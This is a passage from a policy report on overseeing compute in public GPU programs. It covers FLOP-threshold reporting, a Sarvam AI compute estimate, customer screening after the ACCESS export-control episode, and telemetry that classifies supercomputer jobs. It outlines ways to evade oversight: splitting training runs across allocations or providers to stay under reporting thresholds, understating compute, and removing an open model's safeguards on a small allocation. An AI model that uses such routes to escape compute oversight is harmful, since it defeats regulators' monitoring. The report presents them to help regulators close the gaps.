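A whole machine can supply far more compute than a single allocation. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) reports that Isambard-AI has 5,444 H100s. The table shows how long that machine would take to reach each threshold if it did nothing else, and gives the same figures for a site with 75,000 H100 equivalents, the minimum for a fully built EU Gigafactory.

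| Threshold | Isambard-AI (5,444 H100s) | Gigafactory (75,000 H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 13 hours | Under an hour |
| 10²⁵ | 53 days | About 4 days |
| 10²⁶ | About 530 days | About 39 days |

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take all of Isambard-AI for 53 days. Ministers would probably hear about an allocation that large, because it would displace every other project. A Gigafactory could support the same run as a routine allocation, using about 800 GPUs, or 1% of the site, for a year.

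### What Sarvam did with 4,096 GPUs

The largest known award in any of these programs went to the Indian startup Sarvam AI. IndiaAI chose it from 67 applicants and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission* gives the same number and describes the award as the program's largest single allocation. NVIDIA also says Sarvam trained on more than 4,096 H100s, so the size of the award seems well supported.

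Outlook Business names only Yotta Data Services as a supplier of the chips, while Entrepreneur India's *Sarvam AI to Build India’s First Homegrown GenAI Platform in Six Months* reported that the chips would come through companies such as Yotta, Tata Communications and E2E Networks. If the second account is right, no single operator had the whole usage record.

Running 4,096 GPUs for six months gives about 17.9 million GPU-hours. At 40% of peak performance, that is 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about two and a half times the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Sarvam could have reached the threshold in 71 days if it had used every chip to train one model.

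It used far less on the models it released. The Commission's second method estimates training compute, C, from the model's design, as C ≈ 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that the model trains on. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter needs per token, about two to compute an output and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights.

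The formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Sarvam's mixture-of-experts models activate only a fraction of their parameters, so the active number gives a better estimate. Sarvam 30B has 2.4 billion active parameters and trained on 16 trillion tokens, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. This comes to about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Sarvam 105B trained on 12 trillion tokens, and Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) puts its active parameters at about 10 billion, for a total of about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

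The two main training runs together used about 9.5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 4% of what the award could have supplied. At 40% of peak performance, 4,096 H100s would complete both runs in roughly a week.

Several things could explain the gap. The estimate leaves out later training, in which Sarvam fine-tuned the models and trained them on problems with checkable answers. The company also generated large amounts of synthetic training data and ran experiments to choose its data mixture. Some chips may have arrived late or stood idle, and NVIDIA mentions networking bottlenecks that its equipment and software later removed. Outsiders can't tell how much of the gap each factor explains, but the operators' logs would at least record the GPU-hours each job used.

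The plan also changed. Entrepreneur India reported that when the government announced the award, a minister described a model with 70 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size on 12 trillion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, seven times as much as Sarvam 105B. A regulator relying only on the announcement would have expected a much larger training run than the one that took place.

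The finished model's headline parameter count could also mislead a regulator. Sarvam 105B has 106 billion parameters in total, and putting that number into the Commission's formula gives 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is more than ten times the estimate from active parameters and not far below 10²⁵.

India has no FLOP threshold of its own, but the EU's rules may still apply. Sarvam released both models as free downloads, and each took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, so the Commission would probably treat the company as the provider of two general-purpose models on the EU market. The open-source license would exempt Sarvam from most of the documentation requirements, though it would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. Neither model's training compute is close to the level that requires a notification.

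### What a program already knows

When a developer reserves compute through a national program, the reservation becomes an official record. IndiaAI's committee knew in 2025, before Sarvam began training, that it was granting enough compute to pass 10²⁵ FLOP.

The same record can rule projects out. An H100 running at full speed does 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so a project with fewer than about 2.8 million GPU-hours can't reach 10²⁵ FLOP on that allocation alone. For 8-bit training, the cutoff is about 1.4 million GPU-hours. A program body can apply this test to thousands of awards in a spreadsheet, without seeing any project's code, and would clear nearly all of them.

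The operator's meter provides a compute figure that doesn't come from the developer. Heim and colleagues argue that regulators now rely largely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that companies have growing reasons to obscure the facts. An inflated claim would show up quickly, because a project can't have done more FLOP than its metered hours allow.

Detecting an understated claim is harder. Scheduling software records a GPU as busy whenever a user has reserved it, even if it is idle. The standard utilization figure for NVIDIA chips measures only the share of time in which the chip was doing any work, so a chip can score 100% while running at a fifth of its peak. The operator can calculate an upper limit from its own data, but a good estimate requires detailed performance counters or the developer's figures for parameters and tokens.

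For Sarvam, the ceiling at 40% of peak is 27 times the estimate for the two main runs. A gap that wide doesn't prove that a developer hid a model, since failed experiments also use a lot of compute, but an official could ask how the rest of the allocation was used.

### Allocations that add up

About 14 automatic approvals from IndiaAI or seven Gateway awards would supply enough GPU-hours for 10²³ FLOP. That compute would cost about US$50,000 at IndiaAI's subsidized price. Because UKRI caps each project rather than each organization, seven research groups at one university could each hold an award at the same time.

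Training one model with several awards is technically simple if the awards run one after another. Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other data needed to resume training after a crash. A team can save a checkpoint at the end of one allocation and load it at the start of the next. Training one model across separate sites at the same time is harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly over much slower connections.

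A developer that splits its compute across several awards must still report a model that crosses the EU's threshold, because the threshold applies to the cumulative compute behind the model, wherever the developer got it. But each award would look too small to reach the threshold, and only the developer would know the total.

This weakness matters much more at 10²³ than at 10²⁵. A team would need about 1,400 automatic approvals, 700 Gateway awards or 140 full Fast Lane awards to reach the higher figure, and somebody would notice that many. The EU requires no notification at 10²³, so a developer who hid such a run would avoid little more than paperwork.

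Large developers can split a run more easily by starting it on one system and finishing it on another. Suppose a company uses 4.2 million GPU-hours on a commercial cloud, then moves its checkpoint to a subsidized machine for another 3.5 million. The first stage comes to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the second to 5 × 10²⁴. Each operator could accurately report that the project used less than 10²⁵ FLOP on its system, although the model's total exceeded that threshold. The company may have moved for innocent reasons, such as price or the end of a contract. Canada's fund is especially exposed because it pays only part of a company's compute bill, and so is the US program because its users can move between contributors.

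Adding up awards by organization would be a crude remedy, because a university with seven unrelated Gateway projects would appear to have passed 10²³ without training any model near that size. Adding them up by model would be more accurate, but it depends on each applicant saying which model the compute is for.

### Starting from someone else's model

Many users with small allocations fine-tune an openly available model, as the hospital-notes company does. Under the Commission's guidelines, a user becomes the provider of the modified model if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

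If the original model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train, a third of that is 3.3 × 10²⁴, or about 2.3 million GPU-hours. The hospital-notes company's 4,000 hours are about 0.2% of that. Hardly any fine-tuning projects will reach the threshold, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently do. A user could train away a powerful open model's safeguards on a small subsidized allocation without having to report it.

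The rule can matter for smaller models. When a developer doesn't disclose how much compute it used and the user can't estimate it, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, unless the original is a systemic-risk model. A project can use that much compute in about 23,000 GPU-hours, less than half of a full Fast Lane award. The duties are light, since the user documents only its own changes.

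Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The Commission doesn't require them to count the compute that went into the stronger model, but they must count the compute used to generate the outputs if the resulting data isn't public. A distilled model can therefore be much more capable than its FLOP total suggests.

### Who has to report

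In the EU, whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and releases it under its own name must notify. The supercomputing center that ran the job and the program body that approved it have no such duty. Executive Order 14110 went further, directing the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend this to domestic customers at the frontier, but the government revoked the order first.

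Research consortia make it harder to identify the provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the provider of a consortium's model is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself, and the Commission decides case by case. If five universities trained a model together, each using its own allocation, the program body would have five applicants on file, and possibly none of them would be the legal provider. A public agency can also be the provider if it commissions a model and releases it under its own name.

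Under the Act, the Commission requests information about a model from its provider. An operator with accurate logs therefore has no obligation to share them, and may worry that doing so would breach its users' confidentiality. Program bodies could fix this in their terms of access.

### What a useful report would contain

A program body could give a regulator most of what it needs in a one-page report on each large project. A report on Sarvam, filled in from public figures, might have looked like this.

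| Item | Sarvam's entry |
|---|---|
| Organization responsible for the model | Sarvam AI |
| Operator and chips | Yotta, possibly with others; 4,096 H100s |
| GPU-hours granted | 17.9 million |
| Highest possible FLOP (16-bit) | 6.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours used, by job | In the operators' logs |
| Developer's estimate for each model | About 2.3 × 10²³ and 7.2 × 10²³, main training runs only |
| Starting model | None; trained from scratch |
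| Compute from other sources | None, by Sarvam's account |
| Release plans | Free download |

The operator can supply the chip type and the hours, and the program body can calculate the maximum possible FLOP from them. The developer has to supply the rest. The starting model and any outside compute are the most important items, because metering can't detect them.

The program body could file its first report when it grants an allocation, which would match the EU's expectation that developers estimate their compute before training. It would need to update the report if the plan changed, as Sarvam's did, and give the hours used in a final update.

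Writing a report for every small project would waste time, so the program body could require reports only for allocations large enough to reach a threshold if the GPUs ran at full speed. On H100s, the cut-off would be about 28,000 GPU-hours for 10²³ FLOP and 2.8 million for 10²⁵. The lower cut-off would include large Fast Lane awards but exclude single Gateway awards and IndiaAI's automatic approvals. To catch training runs split across allocations, the application form could ask every user, including those below the cut-off, to name the model the compute is for and any other allocations going into it. Some users would lie, but a false answer would breach the terms of access and give the program a clear reason to cut them off.

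## Checking who applies and for what purpose

A program body can also use its application form to screen customers. The national GPU programs already do some of this screening, but mostly to decide who should get public money, and a check designed for that can miss a dangerous applicant.

### The steps of a check

If the hospital-notes company applies for its 4,000 GPU-hours, the program body has to confirm that the company exists and that the person applying works there. A certificate of incorporation, a tax number and an official email address are usually enough to confirm both.

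The program body then has to find out who controls the company. If a holding company abroad owns 60% of the shares, the program body needs the names of the people who own or control that holding company, whom banks call beneficial owners. It can then check those names against government lists of restricted people and organizations, such as the US Commerce Department's Entity List of foreign organizations that can receive controlled US items only under a license. Searching only for the company's name would miss an owner who is on a list.

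Someone also has to judge the stated purpose. A reviewer would probably accept 4,000 GPU-hours for fine-tuning a model on hospital notes, but 400,000 would need an explanation.

The program body has to repeat these checks from time to time, because companies change hands, researchers change jobs and governments add names to their lists.

### A proposal modeled on banking

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how cloud companies could run know-your-customer checks for AI, and proposes that the US government require them for any customer whose compute passes a FLOP threshold.

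| Step | What the cloud company would do |
|---|---|
| Identity | Collect proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and the names of directors and board members, and check them against government registries |
| Control | Identify each beneficial owner, with date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number |
| Lists | Check the US sanctions list and the Entity List, and look for strong ties to a country of concern |
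| Purpose | Get a general description of the planned use, and details of anyone the customer sublets to |
| Repetition | Watch for orders that outgrow the stated project and usage that doesn't fit it |

The proposal uses the US definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company or has substantial control over it. Cloud companies would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Warning signs might include unclear funding, directors who also work for research institutions in a country of concern, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need.

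Egan and Heim suggested starting the threshold at the compute used to train models like GPT-4, which outsiders estimate at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They chose a high threshold to spare smaller customers, and expected most customers to be either far below it or clearly above it. Among the subsidized awards described so far, only Sarvam's could have supplied enough compute to reach it, so a program body that copied the scheme unchanged would screen almost nobody.

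Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks largely ignored a duty to report large cash transactions until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 and reporting jumped. Customers then split their deposits to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to split up their compute in the same way, and suggest that cloud companies share information to detect this, although US antitrust law may make that difficult. Financial firms in the US spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022, so checking everyone this thoroughly could be expensive.

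Purpose is the hardest to check, because a cloud company often can't see the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim propose comparing the customer's stated purpose with the type of cluster they order, how its GPUs are networked and how many chip-hours they use.

### The American rule that stalled

Egan and Heim hoped to build on an order President Trump signed in January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify and record who opens accounts, as a defense against hackers. They suggested light checks for every customer and full checks for those above the AI threshold.

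In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that combined the two concerns. US cloud companies and foreign resellers of their services would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners. They would have collected names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and certified their procedures to the department every year. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department could have banned or restricted accounts held by particular people or in particular countries.

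The department took comments until the end of April 2024 and had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. President Trump then revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for the AI reporting. He left his own 2021 order in place, so the department kept its authority to require identity checks, but it appears not to have issued a final rule since. Egan and Heim found in 2023 that American cloud companies had no general duty to verify who their AI customers were, and that is probably still true.

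The rule might also have applied to public supercomputers, because the 2021 order's definition of cloud services included free ones. But the rule covered only foreign customers, and a foreign collaborator who joins a domestic university's project doesn't seem to be a customer.

### What the programs ask for

IndiaAI's government digital login is a strong identity check. After that, applicants mainly have to prove merit. Under the criteria on IndiaAI's portal, a researcher can qualify with an h-index of at least 5 (five papers cited at least five times each), 150 total citations, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. A startup needs official recognition as a startup, AI experience, and either 5 million rupees in annual revenue or 10 million rupees in funding. Some other applicants need a letter from a senior official or the head of their organization.

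The government usually issues a certificate of startup recognition within two working days. To qualify, a company must have been incorporated in India within the past ten years and have annual turnover of at most 1 billion rupees. None of these tests concerns who owns the company. The researcher tests are no better for identifying risky applicants, because a scientist at a foreign weapons laboratory could easily have an h-index of 30.

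The UK checks employment more closely. Under the Gateway rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, updated in October 2026, a project leader needs a contract with their organization that outlasts the project. Each team member must use their own work email address, not a Gmail account. UKRI now aims to give successful applicants access about one month after they apply, down from two.

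Assessors judge whether the project uses AI in a new way, who will benefit from its outputs, and whether it supports government priorities. They don't score the answers to the compliance questions. UKRI expects project teams to do their own due diligence on partners, under its "trusted research and innovation" principles.

Once a project reaches Isambard-AI, the University of Bristol's *Access Terms* put most of the responsibility on the user. Whoever clicks to accept them binds their institution, which legally promises that its answers in any due diligence assessment are accurate. The institution may transfer data only to and from locations that the university or UKRI has approved. It's also responsible for complying with British and American export controls, and for ensuring that everyone it lets onto the system does too.

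A project can create sub-accounts only for employees of organizations named on its award, and it is responsible for what they do. Bristol can suspend or close accounts if a user breaks the terms. These terms probably make an established university careful, because it has a reputation and future grants to lose. A front company set up for one project has much less to lose, and Bristol might not discover that it had lied until the computing was finished.

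EuroHPC JU's main test is geographic. A user must live, be established or be located in an EU member state or in a country associated with one of the EU funding programs behind the machines. A company can meet this test through a subsidiary registered in Dublin or Warsaw, whoever owns the parent.

The documents that Canada's fund requires come closest to Egan and Heim's list. ISED wants them mainly because it pays up to several million dollars per company, and a company that can't pay its bills is a risk to the budget. They would also help an official looking for a hidden owner.

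### Deserving applicants and risky ones

All these programs assess whether applicants deserve the subsidy. This overlaps with assessing whether they are a risk, since both require checking for a real person, a real organization and a believable project. But a well-qualified applicant with an excellent proposal could also work for a military laboratory, and merit checks would favor that person.

Public programs have one advantage over commercial clouds because experts often read the proposals. ACCESS, an American program funded by the National Science Foundation (NSF), allocates time on university supercomputers. Under its policies, reviewers consider whether the methods suit the research question, whether the requested computing time is justified and whether the work matches any grant supporting it. For the largest requests, ACCESS aims for reviews as rigorous as those for an NSF grant. An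 applicant with a cover story would have to convince specialists in the field, which is much harder than filling in a box on a cloud company's form.

Smaller requests get less of that scrutiny because they use less compute. The smallest ACCESS projects need only an abstract, and the program usually decides within two weeks. The quick tracks in India and Europe also involve less expert attention.

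### ACCESS tightens its rules

ACCESS is the best-documented case of a subsidized computing program adding security checks to merit checks. It's separate from NAIRR, but some organizations are involved in both. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), for example, supplies machines to ACCESS and will help run NAIRR's Operations Center.

A researcher or educator based in the US must lead each project, but the leader can add collaborators, including colleagues abroad. ACCESS requires the leader to play a substantive part in the work and not simply act as a proxy for a foreign researcher. Companies can also apply if they will publish their results.

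In September 2025, after new NSF guidance, ACCESS began requiring every user to belong to a known organization and use an email address from that organization. It did not cancel existing allocations, but it stopped processing new requests from projects that broke the rule (ACCESS, 2025). People with no affiliation, including retired and self-employed researchers, became ineligible.

On 30 September NSF emailed the heads of the computing centers it funds, requiring them to immediately bar anyone associated with four government lists from using the equipment. The lists were the Entity List, the companies named in a 2021 executive order on Chinese military and surveillance firms, and two Defense Department lists, one of Chinese military companies and one of foreign institutions the department considers a research security concern. The next day ACCESS (2025) announced that it would bar anyone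 associated with those lists or with a state sponsor of terrorism.

ACCESS had searched its own records and, according to *2025-09-30* (2025), the minutes of its executive council, had removed eight users because of ties to institutions on the Entity List. ACCESS evidently had some users it should not have had, but it found these eight before any politician complained in public.

### The House committee's letter

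On 15 January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to NSF's interim director urging the agency to revoke all Chinese institutions' access to ACCESS. The committee's staff had found Chinese universities on the program's login page, including the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military, and the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the defense industry.

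Moolenaar pointed out that one ACCESS machine, at Texas A&M University, includes H100s, which US companies need a license to export to China. He argued that Chinese institutions might be getting around export controls by using such chips remotely. He set a deadline of 6 February for records of every Chinese institution with login credentials and, separately, of those approved to use compute, with their projects and allocations.

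The main evidence was a menu in which a reporter searching for "China" saw dozens of Chinese academic institutions, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing*. The menu belongs to CILogon, a service that lets researchers sign in to shared systems with their own university's username and password. Universities around the world join networks that allow this, and their names then appear in the menu for many systems. A listing means that the service can recognize the university's login, not that ACCESS has approved the university or that anyone there has an account.

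A person from a listed university would still have several steps to go before using a GPU. They would need an ACCESS account, and a project leader based in the US would have to add them to a project. The leader would also have to exchange the project's credits for time on a particular machine, and the center that runs the machine can refuse.

| Stage | Who decides | Public evidence about users tied to restricted institutions |
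|---|---|---|
| University appears in the login menu | The university and the login networks | Dozens of Chinese institutions, some of them restricted |
| Person has an ACCESS account | ACCESS | Eight users removed by September 2025 |
| Person belongs to a project | US-based project leader | No published figure |
| Project has time on a machine | Project leader and computing center | No published figure |
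| Person runs jobs | Computing center | No published figure |

Some commentary skipped these stages. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *China May Have Accessed U.S. Supercomputing Resources To Fuel Its Military Modernization* (2026) that numerous Chinese universities had "standing access" to the program. It cited the Nextgov/FCW check as verification, although the reporter had seen only the menu. It also conceded that the extent of the access was unclear.

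Still, it was reasonable to start by asking about the menu. People shouldn't be able to sign in through a university that ACCESS bars, and removing its name from the menu would have been a simple precaution. Moolenaar was also right to ask about projects and allocations, because ACCESS and the centers should have those records.

### How NSF responded

By 26 January NSF was discussing the letter with Congress, according to ACCESS's *2026-01-26* (2026). On 19 February NSF gave ACCESS two weeks to produce a plan for checking international users. The demands, reproduced in ACCESS's *2026-02-24* (2026), would require project leaders to name every international user, give their affiliation, justify including them and attest that they were eligible. ACCESS would verify this before approving a project, have leaders recertify it each year and send NSF a list of international users every six months.

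The executive council's discussions show how much work these requirements involved. According to ACCESS's *2026-03-03* (2026), about 1,300 people who had run jobs in the previous year had a personal email address, such as Gmail or Yahoo. ACCESS had barred such addresses in September but had not removed the old accounts. The program also had more than 700 international users whose accounts it could disable at once. That figure was not limited to countries of concern because NSF had widened the review to all international users.

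A matching email address doesn't prove someone's current affiliation either. Visiting researchers from abroad could keep a University of Illinois address for a long time, and someone who joined from an American university could later move to a restricted one. The council noted both problems and hoped to use project renewals to identify people who had moved.

Users could also get onto the machines without going through ACCESS. The computing centers could create accounts under their own discretionary allocations, and ACCESS could not prevent this. One council member thought the government would hold ACCESS responsible anyway. TACC had begun comparing account records every night and reporting mismatches. The council expected centers to run their own checks instead of assuming that ACCESS had cleared everyone it sent them. Any program that shares its machines among several operators has a similar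 problem, because a user whom one body rejects may get in through another.

Science gateways are a further gap. These websites run visitors' jobs through one shared account on a supercomputer, so the center may not know who requested a particular job. NSF officials thought gateways were a minor concern because visitors never get direct access to the hardware, and the council left them out of its plan for the time being. A gateway that runs a protein-folding program for anyone who visits is probably a small risk, but one that let anonymous visitors fine-tune a language model would deserve more attention.

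The council approved the plan on 3 March, on condition that the program also remove users with personal addresses. On 5 May the committee said it was satisfied. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Supports NSF Reforms to Protect U.S. Supercomputing* (2026), NSF had found "a number of ineligible users" and immediately closed their accounts. Project collaborators would need certifications that they had no affiliation with restricted organizations, and NSF would review international users every six months.

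The committee gave no figure and didn't explain why the users were ineligible. Some may have worked for Chinese military universities, and others may only have used Gmail addresses, since ACCESS was closing those accounts at about the same time. The committee also didn't say how much computing time any of them used, so the public still can't tell whether a restricted institution trained a model on an American public supercomputer or never ran a job.

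The centers could probably calculate how many GPU-hours the closed accounts used by matching those accounts to their job logs. NSF could publish the total without naming anyone.

### From case-by-case judgment to a ban

In a September 2025 email, NSF described its rules as a balance between international collaboration and national security. It dropped the idea of balance for restricted organizations on 8 July 2026, when it announced in *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* that reducing the security risk of projects with them was "not sufficient" and that it would ban those projects. Quaggin (2026), in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*, described the change as a move from case-by-case approval to a full ban.

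Researchers with a leading role on an NSF grant won't be allowed to collaborate on the funded work with a restricted organization or its employees. They also won't be allowed to hold a position there or accept its research money while the grant lasts. They and their universities will have to certify compliance when they apply. NSF planned to introduce the ban, along with its new grant guidance, during the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026.

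The ban mainly concerns grants, but ACCESS's leaders expected it to affect their program too, according to ACCESS's *2026-07-21* (2026). The ban also covers many more lists than the five ACCESS uses. The law firm Steptoe identifies lists from the Departments of War (formerly Defense), Commerce, Treasury, State and Homeland Security, among others.

These lists keep changing. UNC Charlotte's *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions* reports that the Department of War recently updated its list of foreign institutions of concern, one of the five that ACCESS checks. AsiaOne's *Lawmaker calls for US research funding curbs on more Chinese schools* (2026) reports that in October Moolenaar asked the department to put funding restrictions on 58 more Chinese schools and 62 technology labs. If the department agrees, a collaborator who passed every check in September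 could be ineligible by winter.

With a review every six months, that person could keep access for up to six months after the change. A program could instead compare its whole user list with the government lists every night, as TACC does with its account records, and send only new matches to a staff member.

### Objections and replies

Critics of this kind of screening worry about false matches. Names of Chinese institutions appear in several English versions, and some differ by a single word. Moolenaar's letter refers to the National University of Defense Technology, while Nextgov/FCW and FDD write "National University of Defense and Technology". An exact-match search would treat these as two institutions and could let a restricted one through. A looser search would catch both spellings but also flag unrestricted universities with similar names.

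ACCESS's staff ran into this problem when they checked names by hand against the government's combined list. One council member suggested that NSF certify a list of allowed institutions for ACCESS and the centers to share. Giving each institution a permanent ID number would also help. A program can limit the harm from mistakes by suspending an account while a person reviews the match, instead of closing the account at once.

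Checking nationality raises a more serious objection. Many people see it as discrimination to treat a Chinese student at an American university as a suspect. It's also a poor way to find the people a regulator is worried about, since an American or German with a part-time post at a restricted university would pass. Bristol's terms remind users that special British rules control use of the system by nationals of certain countries, so operators in the UK can't decide the question entirely for themselves.

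Supporters of tougher rules reply that affiliations are easy to hide, and that Chinese law can oblige citizens to help the state's intelligence agencies wherever they work. Those are reasons to examine affiliations more closely, but citizenship is still not a good substitute, because most people flagged by citizenship have no connection to a restricted institution. ACCESS's lists are based on association with an organization, which is the better test. ACCESS also requires extra paperwork from all international users, which is broader but at least treats a collaborator in Toronto the same as one in Shanghai.

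Researchers also object to the burden on open science. Under NSF's July notice, universities have to identify prohibited ties before they spend NSF money, but Steptoe notes that NSF hasn't defined "research collaboration". The firm advises universities to look at joint papers, visiting scholars and shared data, and to have a central office handle grant applications instead of individual professors. A false certification can lead to penalties under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government, so a cautious university might discourage legal collaborations.

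NSF replies that its ban follows the Department of War's approach, so universities will face more consistent rules and less paperwork. That argument has some force for universities with grants from both agencies, but it would be stronger if NSF defined the term. Universities can't apply a rule consistently when each has to guess what it covers.

Some of the burden of these checks has little to do with foreign governments. A retired American physicist lost eligibility for ACCESS only because no employer could vouch for her. A program can instead verify people like her directly through a government ID, as India's digital login does.

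Finally, screening takes time, and delay hurts small projects most. If checking one person's affiliation and justification takes 20 minutes, 700 international users would take one staff member about six weeks, and recertification would be due every year. Most of the checking can happen while reviewers read the proposal, so it need not add many days to an application. Long waits are more likely for the few users whose names match a list or whose employers are hard to verify.

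A program body could also match its checks to the size of the request. Checking names against lists takes very little effort, so the body can do it for everyone, including users on the quick tracks. Tracing beneficial owners and questioning a project's purpose take skilled staff, and make more sense for companies seeking hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours than for a student who wants a few hundred. This approach would still miss a skilled user who needs only a small allocation to do harm, such as someone stripping the safeguards from an open model, if nothing in that person's name, employer or proposal looks wrong.

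## Watching for misuse on a shared machine

Once a project starts, only misuse monitoring can show that a user has changed plans or that a stranger has taken over the account. The operator does this monitoring and can learn a lot about a job without opening the user's files. However, it usually can't tell why someone is training a model, which is often what a regulator most wants to know.

### What an operator can see

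Operators know who logs in, when, and from which internet address. Williams and Alam, in *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, describe the design for Isambard-AI in April 2024. Users sign in with their own institution's login plus a second factor, and receive a short-lived certificate. The operator records each project's ID number, leader, start and end dates, quota, description and users. The team had not yet agreed with its funders whether to monitor users' locations.

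The next layer is the scheduler's log, which usually includes each program's name and the GPUs and hours it used. The name is often no help because many programs run under the default name "a.out", as Copos and Peisert (2020) point out in *Catch Me If You Can*.

Nvidia GPUs provide more detail by continuously measuring how busy they are, how much memory a job uses, their temperature and their power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) sampled nine such readings once a second without measurably slowing the job. Deeper profiling can make a job take at least 13 times as long, so an operator couldn't use it routinely. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that these firms often already collect this kind of technical data to improve their service.

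Network traffic shows which machines are working together and how much data enters or leaves the site. A training run mostly moves data between GPUs, while a chatbot with paying customers exchanges small amounts of data with the internet all day.

Code and data are the last layer. On a conventional supercomputer, users keep files on shared storage, so an administrator can usually open any file that the user hasn't encrypted. The barrier to doing so is mainly legal. According to Heim and colleagues, commercial cloud companies look at customer data only with permission, to maintain their systems, or when the law requires it.

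### What each program could use

The UK and EU programs have the best access to these layers because a public center runs the machines. IndiaAI uses private clouds, and a customer who rents a whole machine there may control its operating system. The cloud company would then rely mostly on outside measurements, such as power use and network traffic. In the US program, the supercomputing centers can see about as much as Isambard's operator, but a company that donates cloud credit may share only billing data.

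Canada's fund has the least information about how GPUs are used, because it relies on paperwork. An invoice might show that a company rented 64 GPUs in March, but not whether it trained a model, ran one or left the chips idle.

The table estimates what each program body could obtain in practice. Contracts could change some of the entries.

| Layer | UK and EU centers | IndiaAI | US program | Canada's fund |
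|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logins | Yes, from the center | Portal logins; the rest from the cloud company | From each contributor | No |
| Job records | Yes | Billed hours, perhaps more | Good at supercomputing centers, patchy elsewhere | Billed hours, if the invoice lists them |
| Chip and power readings | Yes | Only if the contract requires them | Mainly at supercomputing centers | No |
| Network traffic | Yes | Only if the contract requires it | Mainly at supercomputing centers | No |
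| Code and data | With a legal basis | Difficult even with one | Varies by contributor | No |

### Recognizing a job from its readings

Workload classification means using these outside signals to infer what kind of job is running. Researchers collect readings from jobs whose type they already know, train a statistical model (a classifier) to tell the types apart, and test it on jobs it hasn't seen.

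The best-known public test comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) released data from a working university supercomputer with 448 GPUs. They ran 3,430 AI training jobs and labeled each with the model it was training. The models came from ten families, such as image classifiers and language models, divided into 26 classes. Entrants had to identify a job's class from about 60 seconds of readings from one GPU.

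A random guess would be right about 4% of the time. The team's best method reached 93% on samples from the middle of a job, but only about 83% on the first minute, probably because most jobs begin by loading data similarly. Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques for Downstream Machine Learning*, raised accuracy above 95% by summarizing each job's readings from start to finish. That is useful for reviewing past jobs, but an operator who wants to stop a job needs an answer while it is running.

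These figures probably overstate the classifier's performance somewhat. Many jobs used several GPUs, and Weiss and colleagues appear to have split the data by GPU, not by job. The classifier could therefore have been trained on data from one GPU and tested on nearly identical data from another GPU in the same job. Heim and colleagues add that the researchers mostly ran the labeled jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real users would have.

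In work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, Whalen, Peisert and Bishop (2012) wanted to recognize programs from the messages that a supercomputer's processors send each other. Centers often grant access for a specific purpose, and the researchers were concerned that users could break the rules by running unauthorized programs. For their paper, *Multiclass Classification of Distributed Memory Parallel Computations*, they gathered 1,681 logs from 29 scientific programs, recording each message's sender, recipient, size and frequency.

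The best classifiers scored about 88% on F1, a measure that falls if a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms. Most errors came from confusing programs that do similar mathematics, such as two materials science programs.

Copos and Peisert, also at the laboratory, tried a simpler method, using a single power meter on a rack of 36 machines. They ran 12 test programs 50 times each and could identify some of them with up to 97% precision, even when other jobs shared the rack. Their approach is to learn what the approved programs look like and flag anything else. This suits a traditional scientific center, where 10 to 50 programs typically make up 60% to 80% of the work, better than an AI center, where users write new training code every week.

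Both Berkeley studies concern ordinary processors and older scientific programs. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) describes a way to label each GPU job on a working machine by whether calculation speed or memory speed limits it. The labels are meant to help users request the right number of GPUs and help operators place jobs efficiently. A center that collects data for these purposes already has most of what it would need to look for misuse.

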